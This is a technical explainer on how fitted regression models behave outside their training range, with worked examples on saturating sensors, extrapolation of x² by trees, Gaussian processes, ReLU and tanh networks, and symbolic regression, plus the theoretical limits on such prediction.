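# When learned models are used outside their training range: synthetic inputs, chosen sampling intervals and the errors that follow

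## Training ranges and the two uses of synthetic inputs

A learned model is a function that a computer fits to examples. Each example pairs one or more inputs with an output, and fitting means adjusting the function until it roughly reproduces the recorded outputs. When the output is a number, such as a concentration or a price, the task is called regression. The examples constrain the function only near their own inputs. Elsewhere the function still returns a number, and nothing about that number shows that the input was far from the examples. Engineers, scientists and banks use fitted functions at inputs the examples did not cover, sometimes without noticing. They also generate synthetic inputs, by a rule or a random draw, to probe an existing model or train a new one.

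A saturating sensor makes a good first example. Thomas, Sousan and colleagues (2018), in *Low-Cost, Distributed Environmental Monitors for Factory Worker Health*, filled a chamber with carbon monoxide and compared cheap sensors with a reference instrument as the gas cleared. Above 15 parts per million (ppm) the cheap sensors levelled off. The team therefore fitted a straight line only to the data below 15 ppm, and got, on average,

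$$\text{sensor reading} = 0.85 \times \text{true concentration} - 1.3 \text{ ppm},$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.99, meaning that the line accounts for 99% of the variation in those readings. Now use the line at 30 ppm, twice the highest concentration behind it. It predicts a reading of 24.2 ppm. A saturated sensor cannot get there. If its reading stays where the line stood at 15 ppm, it shows about 11.5, and the line is off by almost 13 ppm, which is more than the entire reading. The $R^2$ gives no hint of this, since every point behind it came from below 15 ppm.

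The plateau value in that calculation is an assumption. Penn State's *Extrapolation*, a page from a statistics course, describes a case where researchers tested a prediction outside the fitted range. They counted bacterial colonies at urine concentrations from 0 to 5.80 ml per plate and fitted a line, which predicted 34.8 colonies at 11.60 ml. When they ran the experiment at that concentration, they found about 15.1 colonies, fewer than the 16 the line predicts for a plate with no urine.

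An input's training range is the interval it covered in the training data, which was roughly 0 to 15 ppm for the sensor and 0 to 5.80 ml for the bacteria. An input beyond that interval is out of range. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks as Fast Surrogate Models for Electrochemical Flow Reactors* (2026) expresses how far beyond as a percentage of the range's width. By this measure, both examples above are 100% beyond the range.

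### Inside every range and far from all data

With several inputs, the training ranges together form a box. Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, write it as the set of points $x$ with

$$\min_i x_j^{(i)} \le x_j \le \max_i x_j^{(i)} \quad \text{for every input } j,$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th training example. The box is trivial to compute, and it can be mostly empty.

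Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, built an example with two inputs. Each input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the two have a correlation of 0.9, so the 200 training points cluster along the diagonal of the unit square. Neither coordinate of the point (0.9, 0.1) is unusual on its own, but when the first input is 0.9, the chance that the second is 0.1 or lower is about one in 86 million, so the model has almost certainly never had an example nearby. The true output depended only on the first input. A random forest (an average over many decision trees) got this roughly right near the diagonal, but in the empty corners its predictions also varied with the second input.

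The training domain is the region where the training examples lie, which is often a small part of the box. Interpolation is prediction inside the training domain, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. Predicting at (0.9, 0.1) is therefore extrapolation, even though each input is within its range.

Where the domain ends is partly a matter of choice, because it has no unique definition, as Schultz, Wang and colleagues note in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (2024). A common candidate is the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every training point. For the correlated pair, the hull is a band around the diagonal that leaves out the far corners. However, the hull can include regions that have no training data. If the training points lie on a circle, for example, it includes the empty middle, as Schultz and colleagues point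 out. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) reports case studies in which the hull ignored holes and gaps between clusters and so overestimated the region where a model was valid.

Density handles holes better. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each of the $N$ training points and averages them,

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_h\!\left(x - x^{(i)}\right),$$

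where $K_h$ is the bump and $h$ its width. The estimate is near zero both in the corner of the square and in the middle of the circle. The price is that somebody has to choose $h$ and a cut-off below which a point counts as outside. Across several model types and materials data sets, Schultz and colleagues found that low-density points generally came with larger errors and with less reliable uncertainty estimates.

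The choice of definition matters quite a lot when a model has many inputs. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use the hull as their definition and show that above about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside it. For points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, changing this would take about $2^{d/2}/d$ examples, or some 11 trillion at $d = 100$. Image classifiers work well anyway, so they conclude that hull membership is a poor guide to accuracy. That seems right for images, but the argument is weaker for a model with three or five physical inputs, where the hull is easy to fill and leaving it often means entering a new physical regime.

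Even in low dimensions, the hull is only a rough guide to where a model will be accurate. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a model may do better just outside the hull, close to known points, than inside it where points are sparse, though it adds that outside is usually harder. Gaps in the training data also don't always cause large errors. In *Deep learning for nano-photonic materials*, Wiecha (2023) removed the middle of the training data for a small neural network fitted to a polynomial. The network bridged the gap fairly well but failed immediately past the outer edges.

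Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of training inputs and that of the inputs met in use. A shift can cause errors by requiring the model to extrapolate, but it can also keep every input within the training range and change only the proportions. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) gives an example in which a model of droplet diameters in microfluidic chips had an average error of about 5% on held-out rows of its own data table and about 11% on measurements from other publications. Its error intervals were built to contain the true value 90% of the time, but did so for 55% of the outside measurements.

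The applicability domain is the region in which someone claims a model's predictions are reliable, whereas the training domain is determined by the data. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) illustrates the applicability domain with a linear model that is good only on the interval from −1 to 1.

### Synthetic queries and synthetic training data

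People use synthetic inputs in two quite different situations, and advice that suits one can be exactly wrong for the other.

Synthetic queries are artificial inputs given to a model already fitted to observed data, often drawn from wider intervals than the data covered. Hooker and Mentch wrote about a standard example, in which analysts measure an input's importance by shuffling its column in the data and checking how much worse the model predicts. Shuffling breaks the link between correlated inputs. In the two-input case above, the shuffled points fill the whole square, so much of the importance score depends on predictions in corners that the original data left empty. In a simulation with ten inputs, two correlated inputs scored higher than three others with the same true effect, for both random forests and neural networks. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*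 (2026) calls the results of such shuffling "impossible data" and includes retired children as an example.

Prediction errors far from the training data are a more serious problem in optimisation. Zhu and Burer study problems in which a solver searches for the input with the best predicted outcome, such as the concrete mixture with the highest predicted strength. A random query reaches a bad prediction only by chance, but this search tends to select inputs for which the model's predictions are too favourable, and those are often far from the data. The answer can then be optimal according to the model but severely suboptimal or even infeasible in reality. Zhu and Burer add a constraint that keeps the search near the training data.

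With synthetic training data, the artificial inputs are created before the model, and real inputs arrive only after training. A designer picks a sampling interval for each input (a lower and an upper bound), draws values from it, obtains an output for each draw and trains a model on the results. Very often this model is a surrogate, a fast learned model that imitates a slow simulator. *Machine Learning Surrogate Model for Accelerating InGaAs/GaAs Quantum Well Laser Design* (2026) describes a surrogate for semiconductor lasers, trained on simulated designs with a waveguide layer up to 500 nm thick. The authors took one design and increased the thickness past that limit. The surrogate's predictions diverged from the simulator's, and for the laser's internal loss, one of the two predicted quantities, the surrogate immediately predicted a trend in the wrong direction. The authors tested only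 a single sweep of this one parameter, and they expect the rate of divergence to depend on which parameter is changed.

Widening the interval for synthetic queries therefore moves them further from the fixed model's training data, whereas widening it for synthetic training data extends the training range so that more real inputs fall inside. The wider training range also reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends on how the designer chooses the bounds.

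### Where the labels come from

Moving the edge of the training range helps only if the target values for the synthetic inputs are informative. That depends on the labeller, which supplies those values. The labeller may be a simulator, a formula taken as true, or another learned model.

Someone who wants the carbon monoxide line to cover 0 to 30 ppm could draw synthetic concentrations between 15 and 30 ppm and label them with the fitted line itself. Refitting by least squares would return the same line, because it already minimised the squared error on the old points and has zero error on the new ones. The nominal training range would double and $R^2$ would rise, but the error at 30 ppm would still be almost 13 ppm. If the same concentrations were instead labelled with a simulator of the sensor's electronics, including the voltage ceiling, the new points would lie on the plateau near 11.5.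 A refitted straight line would then fit badly, which is useful to know, and a more flexible model could learn the bend.

The simulator adds information because its answer at 30 ppm comes from outside the fitted data. It is only as good as what went into it. A simulator without the ceiling would also return 24.2, and a model trained on its output would be wrong at 30 ppm despite being within its training range. The laser study measured agreement between surrogate and simulator, which does not establish agreement with a manufactured laser.

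Synthetic points labelled by a learned model can sometimes reduce error where real data are sparse. For each of six data sets, Ramlan, Kronberger and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Data Improve Symbolic Regression Extrapolation Performance?*, trained "teacher" models, used them to label synthetic points in sparse regions, and trained "student" models on the real and synthetic points together. Error in the sparse regions fell in 52 of 96 combinations of data set, teacher and student. One pairing, in which the teacher and the student both searched for explicit formulas but selected them by different criteria, improved on every data set. Other pairings did badly, and on one data set a teacher more than doubled a neural network's error.

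The teacher's labels sometimes help, although a little over half is a weak record. The labels are only the teacher's predictions for the new region, and the student gains by copying them if they are steadier than its own would have been. They add no new facts about the region, and the procedure doesn't show whether the teacher's predictions are better than the student's. The test was also mild, because the teacher seldom labelled points far from real data. Ramlan and colleagues count the sparsest tenth of the data as extrapolation and make synthetic points by adding small random shifts to those examples.

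### Calibration, forward models and inverse models

Many of these models are used for calibration, which for instruments and pricing models means choosing parameters so that the output matches observations. (Calibration can also refer to whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, which is a different subject.) In *Visibility-Based Calibration of Low-Cost Particulate Matter Sensors*, Ronen (2025) ran cheap dust sensors beside a reference and divided the reference concentration by the raw reading. The ratio averaged 0.4, so a raw reading of 1 mg/m³ is corrected to 0.4 mg/m³. The factor applies to one kind of dust and to readings below 2 mg/m³, the level at which the sensor saturates. A bank does something similar when it adjusts the volatility and other parameters of an option-pricing formula until the formula reproduces market prices.

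A forward model $F$ maps parameters $\theta$ to observable quantities. Calibrating with it means searching for the $\theta$ that minimizes $\lVert F(\theta) - y\rVert^2$, where $y$ is the observation. When $F$ is slow, a surrogate can replace it, and the search will then cover the whole sampled parameter space. If the surrogate is inaccurate in some region, a good fit there may reflect its error rather than the physics. *A differentiable machine learning small-angle X-ray scattering analysis framework* (2026) checks for this on 1,024 held-out simulations and finds that the error stays roughly flat across the range of most parameters.

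An inverse model maps observations directly to parameters, without a search. A designer can make synthetic pairs by drawing $\theta$ from chosen intervals and computing $F(\theta)$, then train the model to predict $\theta$ from $F(\theta)$. The sampling intervals bound the training outputs, but the training inputs are whatever observations $F$ produced, so a designer can't tell from the intervals alone whether a real observation is in range.

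The carbon monoxide sensor shows how this can go wrong without anyone noticing. Inverting the line converts a reading of about 11.5 to 15 ppm. Under the plateau assumption, the sensor gives that same reading at 30 ppm and at 50 ppm, the workplace limit that Thomas and colleagues cite. They judged the sensor adequate for the levels they expected in the factory, but at 50 ppm the reading would still be inside its training range and the converted value would look ordinary.

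Evidence on the size and frequency of such errors comes from proofs, controlled experiments, back-tests and field records. Proofs can cover every function in a class, but only under assumptions about that class which the data alone cannot confirm. In controlled experiments, researchers can compute the true answer at any input and so measure the error exactly, though only for functions they chose. Back-tests on market data use inputs that nobody designed. Because market data do not include the "true" parameters of a pricing model, a back-test can measure only how well the calibrated model reproduces prices. Field records from deployed sensors and forecasting systems are the most relevant to users. However, they show the error only where a trusted reference was also running, and the effect of leaving the training range is mixed up with the effects of ageing hardware, changed conditions and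 other events during the same period.

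## How different models continue beyond their training data

Suppose a training set contains exact values of $y = x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3, and someone asks the fitted model for a prediction at $x = 6$. The true value is 36. The input lies beyond the training range by 50% of the range's width, half as far in relative terms as the sensor at 30 ppm. Many kinds of model fit these data almost perfectly. The data cannot select the right continuation, so the prediction at 6 depends on the form of the model. In idealised versions the answers are:

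| Model | Prediction at $x = 6$ | Prediction at $x = 60$ |
|---|---|---|
| True function | 36 | 3,600 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 36 | 3,600 |
| Decision tree or random forest | about 9 | about 9 |
| ReLU network that continues its edge slope | about 27 | about 351 |
| Network of tanh units | depends on the weights | a constant that depends on the weights |
| Gaussian process, standard kernel, prior mean 0 | near 0 | 0 |

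### Polynomials and the growth of small errors

A quadratic model has the form $f(x) = a + bx + cx^2$. With exact data at three or more different inputs, only $a = b = 0$ and $c = 1$ give zero error, so least squares finds those values and $f(6) = 36$. This prediction is correct because the analyst chose a family that contains the true function. If the data are spread evenly over the range, a straight line fitted to them is flat by symmetry and predicts 3, the average of $x^2$, at every input.

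A polynomial of degree 20 can also represent $x^2$, and with exact data and exact arithmetic it returns 36 too. Small errors in the data change this completely. The standard illustration is the Chebyshev polynomial of degree $n$:

$$T_n(x) = \cos(n \arccos x) \ \text{ for } |x| \le 1, \qquad T_n(x) = \cosh(n \operatorname{arccosh} x) \ \text{ for } x > 1.$$

Between −1 and 1, the Chebyshev polynomial $T_n(x)$ equals $\cos(n \arccos x)$, so it stays within ±1. Past 1 it equals $\cosh(n \operatorname{arccosh} x)$, which grows exponentially with $n$. At $x = 1.1$, $\operatorname{arccosh} x$ is about 0.4436, so $T_{20}(1.1) \approx \cosh(8.871)$, or about 3,560. This is the largest value at 1.1 for any polynomial of degree 20 that stays within ±1 on the interval.

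Scaling the interval from −1 to 1 up to −3 to 3 moves the point 1.1 to $x = 3.3$ and the point 2 to $x = 6$. For a polynomial of degree 20, an error of at most 0.001 inside the range can therefore grow to 3.6 at $x = 3.3$ and to about 140 million at $x = 6$, because $T_{20}(2)$ is about $1.4 \times 10^{11}$. For a quadratic, the factor at $x = 6$ is only $T_2(2) = 7$, so the same error stays below 0.01.

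Random errors rarely combine in the worst way, but they grow almost as fast as they would if they did. With 1,000 evenly spaced observations of $x^2$, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1, the standard error of the prediction at $x = 6$ is about 0.04 for a quadratic fit and about 750 million for a degree-20 fit.

Runge's phenomenon is a related failure inside the range. In 1901 Carl Runge showed that polynomials through equally spaced points can get worse near the ends of the interval as their degree rises. The usual example is $1/(1+25x^2)$ between −1 and 1. The function never exceeds 1, but the largest error is about 2 at degree 10 and about 60 at degree 20. The error of a polynomial $p$ through the points $x_0, \dots, x_n$ is

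$$f(x) - p(x) = \frac{f^{(n+1)}(\xi)}{(n+1)!} \prod_{i=0}^{n} (x - x_i)$$

for some $\xi$ in the smallest interval that contains $x$ and all the points. With equal spacing, the product is much larger near the ends than in the middle. Past the last point every factor increases with $x$, so the product grows without limit. Packing the points more densely towards the ends cures Runge's problem for this function, but it does nothing about the growth outside. (For $x^2$ the third derivative is zero, which is why exact data give no error at all.)

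### Trees and forests

A regression tree applies a series of threshold tests, such as whether $x$ is at most 2.9, and the results lead to a leaf. Under squared error, the prediction in a leaf is the mean output of the training examples that reach it, as described in *Decision Trees*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn. The thresholds lie midway between neighbouring training inputs. No training input here is above 3, so no threshold is either. An input of 6 therefore gets the same result as an input of 3 on every test and reaches the same leaf.

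If that leaf holds only the point at $x = 3$, the prediction is 9. If it holds all the points from 2.8 to 3, the prediction is their average, about 8.4. A random forest grows each tree on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training data. Any given point, including the one at $x = 3$, is missing from about 37% of these samples, so the forest predicts the same value, slightly below 9, at $x = 6$, 60 and 6,000.

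This limit matters when the true output keeps rising. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) calls it the main weakness of tree ensembles, and mentions extended plants, degrading panels and weather new to the plant. But Olivier (2018), in *Difference between linear model and tree-based regressor*, a post on scikit-learn's mailing list, points out that the flat continuation can be a benefit because it rules out absurd predictions such as negative ages. The flat continuation can also be right by luck. A tree fitted to the carbon monoxide readings below 15 ppm would predict about 11.5 at 30 ppm, which matches the assumed plateau, but only because the sensor happens to flatten where the data stop.

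Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, replace the constant in each leaf with a Gaussian process, which determines the leaf's predictions when an input falls outside its training data. They report substantial gains in extrapolation tests.

### Gaussian processes and the prior mean

A Gaussian process combines a prior mean $m$, the prediction in the absence of data, with a kernel $k(x, x')$, which specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. With exact data its prediction is

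$$f(x) = m + \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad \alpha = K^{-1}(y - m),$$

where $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. A standard choice of kernel is $k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2\right)$, which falls towards zero as two inputs move apart. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly.

With training points at the seven whole numbers from −3 to 3, $\ell = 1$ and $m = 0$, the fitted curve passes through all seven points, then predicts 6.5 at $x = 4$, 1.5 at $x = 5$ and 0.13 at $x = 6$. At $x = 6$, the nearest training point is three length scales away, so the kernel is $e^{-4.5}$, or 0.011, which multiplies a coefficient of 11.9. The other six points contribute almost nothing. If the analyst had set the prior mean to the average of the seven outputs, the curve would have returned to 4 instead of 0.

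The prediction returns to the prior mean over a distance set by the length scale $\ell$, which can be long. As $\ell$ increases, the curve through these seven exact points approaches the polynomial through them, $x^2$, so the prediction at 6 approaches 36. Software usually estimates $\ell$ from the data, and very smooth data tend to produce a large value. The prediction is therefore near 0 several length scales beyond the data but may be far from 0 at closer inputs. Unlike a plain tree, a Gaussian process also supplies a standard deviation, which rises back to its prior value over the same distance.

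### ReLU networks and straight lines

A ReLU network consists of units that output $\max(0, z)$. With one input and one hidden layer, the whole network is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i \max(0,\, w_i x + c_i).$$

Each unit adds one kink, at $x = -c_i/w_i$, and between kinks the function is straight. Training places kinks where the data curve, and past the last one the slope never changes again. The slope of $x^2$ at the edge is 6, so a network that matches it continues as $6x - 9$ and predicts 27 at $x = 6$. The error is

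$$x^2 - (6x - 9) = (x-3)^2,$$

which is 0.01 at 3.1, 9 at 6 and 3,249 at 60.

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained networks with twelve hidden units on the same function and range. When they increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error inside the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12, so most of the gain came from better placement of the kinks. The last straight piece still has some width, which lowers the prediction a little. If it runs from 2.5 to 3 and meets the curve at both ends, its slope is 5.5 and the prediction at 6 is 25.5.

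With several inputs, the kinks become boundaries that divide the input space into regions, and on each region the network computes one linear function plus a constant. Rocha and colleagues trace bad extrapolation to the outermost regions. No data lie out there to prompt further boundaries, so these regions extend to infinity, and each applies its formula at any distance. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, had already proved the limiting behaviour for ReLU networks of any fixed depth and width. For each direction $u$ there are a matrix $W_u$ and a vector $b_u$ such that

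$$\lVert f(zu) - z W_u u - b_u \rVert \to 0 \quad \text{as } z \to \infty.$$

The theorem holds for any weights, trained or not. It doesn't establish how far out the straight part begins, and a network could in principle have a kink at $x = 5$.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, address that gap by taking training into account. They consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error in the neural tangent kernel regime. This means that the network is infinitely wide, that its random starting weights have a particular scaling, and that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. For any direction $v$ from the origin, starting at the point $tv$ and moving on by $hv$, they prove that there is a constant slope $\beta_v$ with

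$$\left| \frac{f(tv + hv) - f(tv)}{h} - \beta_v \right| < \epsilon \quad \text{for } t = O(1/\epsilon).$$

The departure from a straight line therefore shrinks as $1/t$. The slope depends on the training data and the direction, so a one-dimensional fit can have different slopes on its two sides.

The proof uses the same kind of formula as a Gaussian process. In this regime the trained network's expected prediction is

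$$f(x) = \big(\Theta(x, x_1), \dots, \Theta(x, x_n)\big)\, \Theta_{\text{train}}^{-1}\, y,$$

where the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x, x')$ measures how similarly small changes in the weights affect the outputs at $x$ and $x'$. The standard Gaussian-process kernel fades with distance, which takes the prediction back to the prior mean. The kernel of a ReLU network instead grows with the size of the input, which produces a line. Intuitively, each random unit switches on or off at most once along a ray, and the share that has yet to switch falls like $1/t$.

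Real networks are finite and take finite training steps, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. But when Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of ordinary trained networks outside the data, along directions from the origin, $R^2$ always exceeded 0.99. This held across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. Along these directions, the predictions are effectively linear from almost the edge of the training data outward.

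Later theory relaxes other parts of the idealisation. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) proves that, for several optimisers used in practice, including Adam, a network's expected prediction is approximately its starting output plus a weighted sum over the training examples. The kernel in this formula can change during training. The paper's assumptions exclude ReLU units, so the result supports the general picture but does not extend the theorem of Xu and colleagues.

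### When a straight line is the right answer

If the true function is linear, a linear continuation can be exactly right, but only if the training data cover enough directions. Xu and colleagues prove this for a target $g(x) = \beta^\top x$ with $d$ input variables. The training distribution must cover a connected region that every ray from the origin meets, such as a box with the origin inside it. Under the same assumptions about training, the network then converges to $\beta^\top x$ everywhere as the number of examples grows. They also show that $2d$ examples can be enough if they are $d$ mutually perpendicular input vectors and their negatives. In their experiments, errors became much larger when some input variables took only positive values or one never varied.

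An ordinary linear regression needs less data, because any $d$ linearly independent examples determine $\beta$. The network is more flexible, so it needs more data to fix its slope in every direction. Many physical inputs, such as concentrations and pressures, are always positive, so their raw values fail the condition. Subtracting each input's average centers the data on the origin. This adds a constant term to the target, which can be removed by subtracting the average output.

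The function $|x|$ consists of two straight pieces, and Rocha and colleagues report that a ReLU network trained on an interval containing the corner continues it beyond that interval with essentially no error. They add that the training data must include every corner of the function. A network large enough to represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth will still fail if its training data contain only three.

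From cases like these, Rocha and colleagues conclude that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its internal form is equivalent to the process that generated the data. This criterion is reasonable for accuracy at any distance from the training range, but it seems too strict for many practical uses, since the error of the ReLU line at 3.1 is only 0.01.

The match between unit and target matters for other activations too. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network with squaring units extrapolated a quadratic well, but a four-layer version did not, because stacking squares produces polynomials of higher degree.

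### Other activations and normalisation

A tanh unit levels off at −1 and 1. If tanh replaces $\max(0, z)$ in the formula for a one-layer network, each unit's contribution approaches $+a_i$ or $-a_i$ as $x$ grows, so the output approaches a constant. Ziyin and colleagues prove this for tanh networks of any fixed depth and width.

The output keeps rising past 9, the last value in the data, before it levels off. To follow $x^2$, the network must have a slope of about 6 at the edge of the data, so some of its units are still far from levelling off there. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid units, which are rescaled tanh units, and measured plateaus near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These levels come from the fitted weights, and the data do not determine them. A saturating network does well far outside the training range if the true function also saturates and the range is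 wide enough to show where.

GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in modern language models. A single GELU unit rises on one side and is flat on the other, but a network that fits $x^2$ generally needs units with positive input weights and units with negative ones. The 64-unit network of Rocha and colleagues had 34 positive and 30 negative input weights, and its slopes far from the data were 5.50 on one side and −5.93 on the other. At $x = 200$ it returned about 1,100, against a true value of 40,000. Of 15 such networks, 14 diverged on both sides.

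Layer normalisation can also stop the growth. For each input, it rescales the values in a layer to have mean zero and variance one. If an input ten times larger makes every value in the layer about ten times larger, the rescaling cancels that factor. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one layer normalisation step anywhere in an infinitely wide, fully connected network keeps the network's output bounded for every training set and every input. The paper also shows that without this step, some training sets make the output grow without limit. Both results concern the average over random starting weights after training to convergence.

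In tests with a sine, a line and a quadratic, ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend beyond the edge of the training data, while normalised ones soon levelled off. In a further test, models trained on proteins below a certain surface area were tested on larger ones. The normalised networks reached an $R^2$ of 0.50, compared with 0.31 for the ordinary network and 0.27 for XGBoost, a tree ensemble. On proteins within the training range, all of them scored between 0.58 and 0.61, so validation within that range would barely have separated them.

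A bounded output can still be inaccurate. For $x^2$, any constant eventually has a larger error than the ReLU network's line, and Ziomek and colleagues say that continuing a linear trend is sometimes the right choice. A designer who knows how the true function behaves at large inputs can build that behaviour into the network.

### Images, text and the drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found another pattern in networks with high-dimensional inputs. As images or texts became less like the training data, predictions moved towards the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the average training loss when the model ignores its input:

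$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(c, y_i).$$

For squared error, this is the mean training output, which would be 3 for $x^2$ with evenly spread data. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each class. The trend appeared in both convolutional networks and transformers, across eight data sets and three loss functions.

Kang and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, training shapes the weights to respond to a small set of directions that familiar inputs share. Unfamiliar inputs have less of their signal in those directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer until the network's constant terms dominate the output. They support this part with a proof for a simplified class of ReLU networks. Second, the constants alone gave an output close to $c^*$ when they set the signal in a late layer to zero. Networks trained to output a standard deviation as well as a mean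 gave larger standard deviations for unfamiliar inputs, as the constant solution requires, so the predictions don't just shrink towards zero.

The pattern has exceptions. Images of digits altered to mislead a classifier produced stronger internal signals and moved predictions away from the constant. A network that estimates age from photographs drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred, but predicted higher ages when they contained speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suspect that it treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

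These results are compatible with the theorems about straight lines, mainly because the two involve different changes to the input. Blur, rotation or a new drawing style alters an image's content but leaves pixel values at roughly their usual size, whereas the theorems let the input grow without limit. Ziomek and colleagues add that in very high dimensions the kernel is nearly constant for inputs of moderate size. Rocha and colleagues also point to normalisation and bounded outputs, but normalisation cannot be the full explanation, since Kang and colleagues saw similar internal behaviour in networks without it. For a model with a few physical inputs and an unrestricted numerical output, a straight line or a plateau is the better prediction.

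Designers can make use of this drift where it occurs. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer when classifying an image. The reward was 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten classes, the constant solution is −3.5 for every class and 0 for declining. The network declined more often as the images became less familiar, while an ordinary classifier almost never declined.

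### Formulas found by search

Symbolic regression searches for an explicit formula. The evolutionary version starts with random expressions, keeps those that fit best, and repeatedly mutates and recombines them. In an unrestricted search, the form of the continuation beyond the training data depends on the formula selected, whereas for a tree or a ReLU network it is known before training.

If an evolutionary search finds the formula $x \cdot x$, the prediction is 36 at 6 and 3,600 at 60. Rocha and colleagues recovered a harder function, $\sin(x^2 + y^2)$, exactly, using a systematic search through possible expressions rather than an evolutionary one. They trained on 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the origin, and the formula stayed correct to rounding error on the more distant points they tested. A neural network with sine units fitted the training data closely but had errors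 above 1 at distances from 2.2 to 4, although the function's values always lie between -1 and 1.

A wrong formula can also fit the training data almost as well. Both $200(1 - \cos 0.1x)$ and $200(\cosh 0.1x - 1)$ stay within 0.07 of $x^2$ throughout the training range. At 6, where $x^2$ is 36, they give 34.9 and 37.1, which are closer than any of the networks' predictions. At 60, where $x^2$ is 3,600, they give about 8 and about 40,000. If a formula includes division, its denominator can reach zero just outside the training range. For example, $x^2 + 0.01/(6.001 - x)$ differs from $x^2$ by less than 0.004 inside the range, but it gives 46 at 6 and is undefined at 6.001.

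With exact data, a search that scores candidates by fit will rank $x^2$ above all three. With noise of 0.1 and only a few dozen observations, the fit hardly distinguishes them, so the search chooses largely by its penalty for complexity. That penalty helps when the true formula is short and the search has the operators to build it. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine from the available operators, the search still returned a formula, without warning. The only sign of a problem was the remaining error on the training data, which was far too large for data without noise. With noisy measurements, an analyst would need a good independent estimate of the noise to recognize that the error was too large.

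## What can and cannot be proved about prediction outside the range

The universal approximation theorem, the best-known theorem about neural networks, does not cover predictions outside the training range. It guarantees that a network with enough units can come as close as desired to any continuous function, but only on a compact set, which for numerical inputs means a closed and bounded region such as the interval from −3 to 3. A network within 0.001 of $x^2$ on that interval satisfies the theorem whatever it predicts at 6. Most statistical guarantees have a similar limit. In *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note that such guarantees typically assume bounded or thin-tailed data, and test inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs.

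No theorem can do better without further assumptions. Any function that fits the data fits equally well if we add $1000\,e^{-1/(x-3)}$ for $x > 3$ and nothing for $x \le 3$, but its prediction at 6 rises by about 717. Requiring smoothness doesn't exclude this addition, because all its derivatives are zero at 3.

### Two functions that the data cannot tell apart

With noisy data, the two functions only need to agree closely. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, consider outputs that come from one of two functions, $P_1$ or $P_2$, plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Over the training inputs, the root-mean-square difference between the functions is at most $\varepsilon$. For any procedure that uses $n$ such observations to decide which function produced them, they prove that

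$$\min_{k} \Pr(\text{correct decision when } P_k \text{ is true}) \le \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Since $\Phi(0) = 1/2$, no procedure does much better than a coin toss when $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$ is small compared with $\sigma$. This includes comparing training errors and cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model to part of the data and scores it on the rest.

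Their main example is $\sin x$ and its Taylor polynomial of degree 9,

$$x - \frac{x^3}{3!} + \frac{x^5}{5!} - \frac{x^7}{7!} + \frac{x^9}{9!},$$

on the interval from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The two differ by at most 0.007 there. At $3\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. With evenly spread inputs $\varepsilon$ is about 0.00145, so for 1,000 observations with noise of 0.1 the bound is 0.59. It takes about 51,000 observations before the bound allows a procedure to be right 95% of the time.

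Aguilar and colleagues then trained several models on noise-free values of $\sin x$ and tested them between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. Some models received $x$ as input and others received $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. TabPFN is a pretrained model for tables of data, and TimesFM is a pretrained forecaster for time series. Each error is the mean absolute error as a percentage of the mean absolute true value.

| Model | Input | Error in the training range | Error from $\pi$ to $3\pi$ |
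|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | $x$ | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Neural network | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | $x$ | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| TimesFM | $x$ | not reported | 8.9% |
| TimesFM | $\sin x$, $\cos x$ added | not reported | 1.0% |

The change of input works because $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ repeat every $2\pi$. Every test input maps to a pair of values already covered in training, so the task becomes interpolation. The example favors the method because one of the two new inputs, $\sin x$, is the answer. The result also depends entirely on the sine being the true function. The same network's predictions were off by 99.8% when scored against the polynomial.

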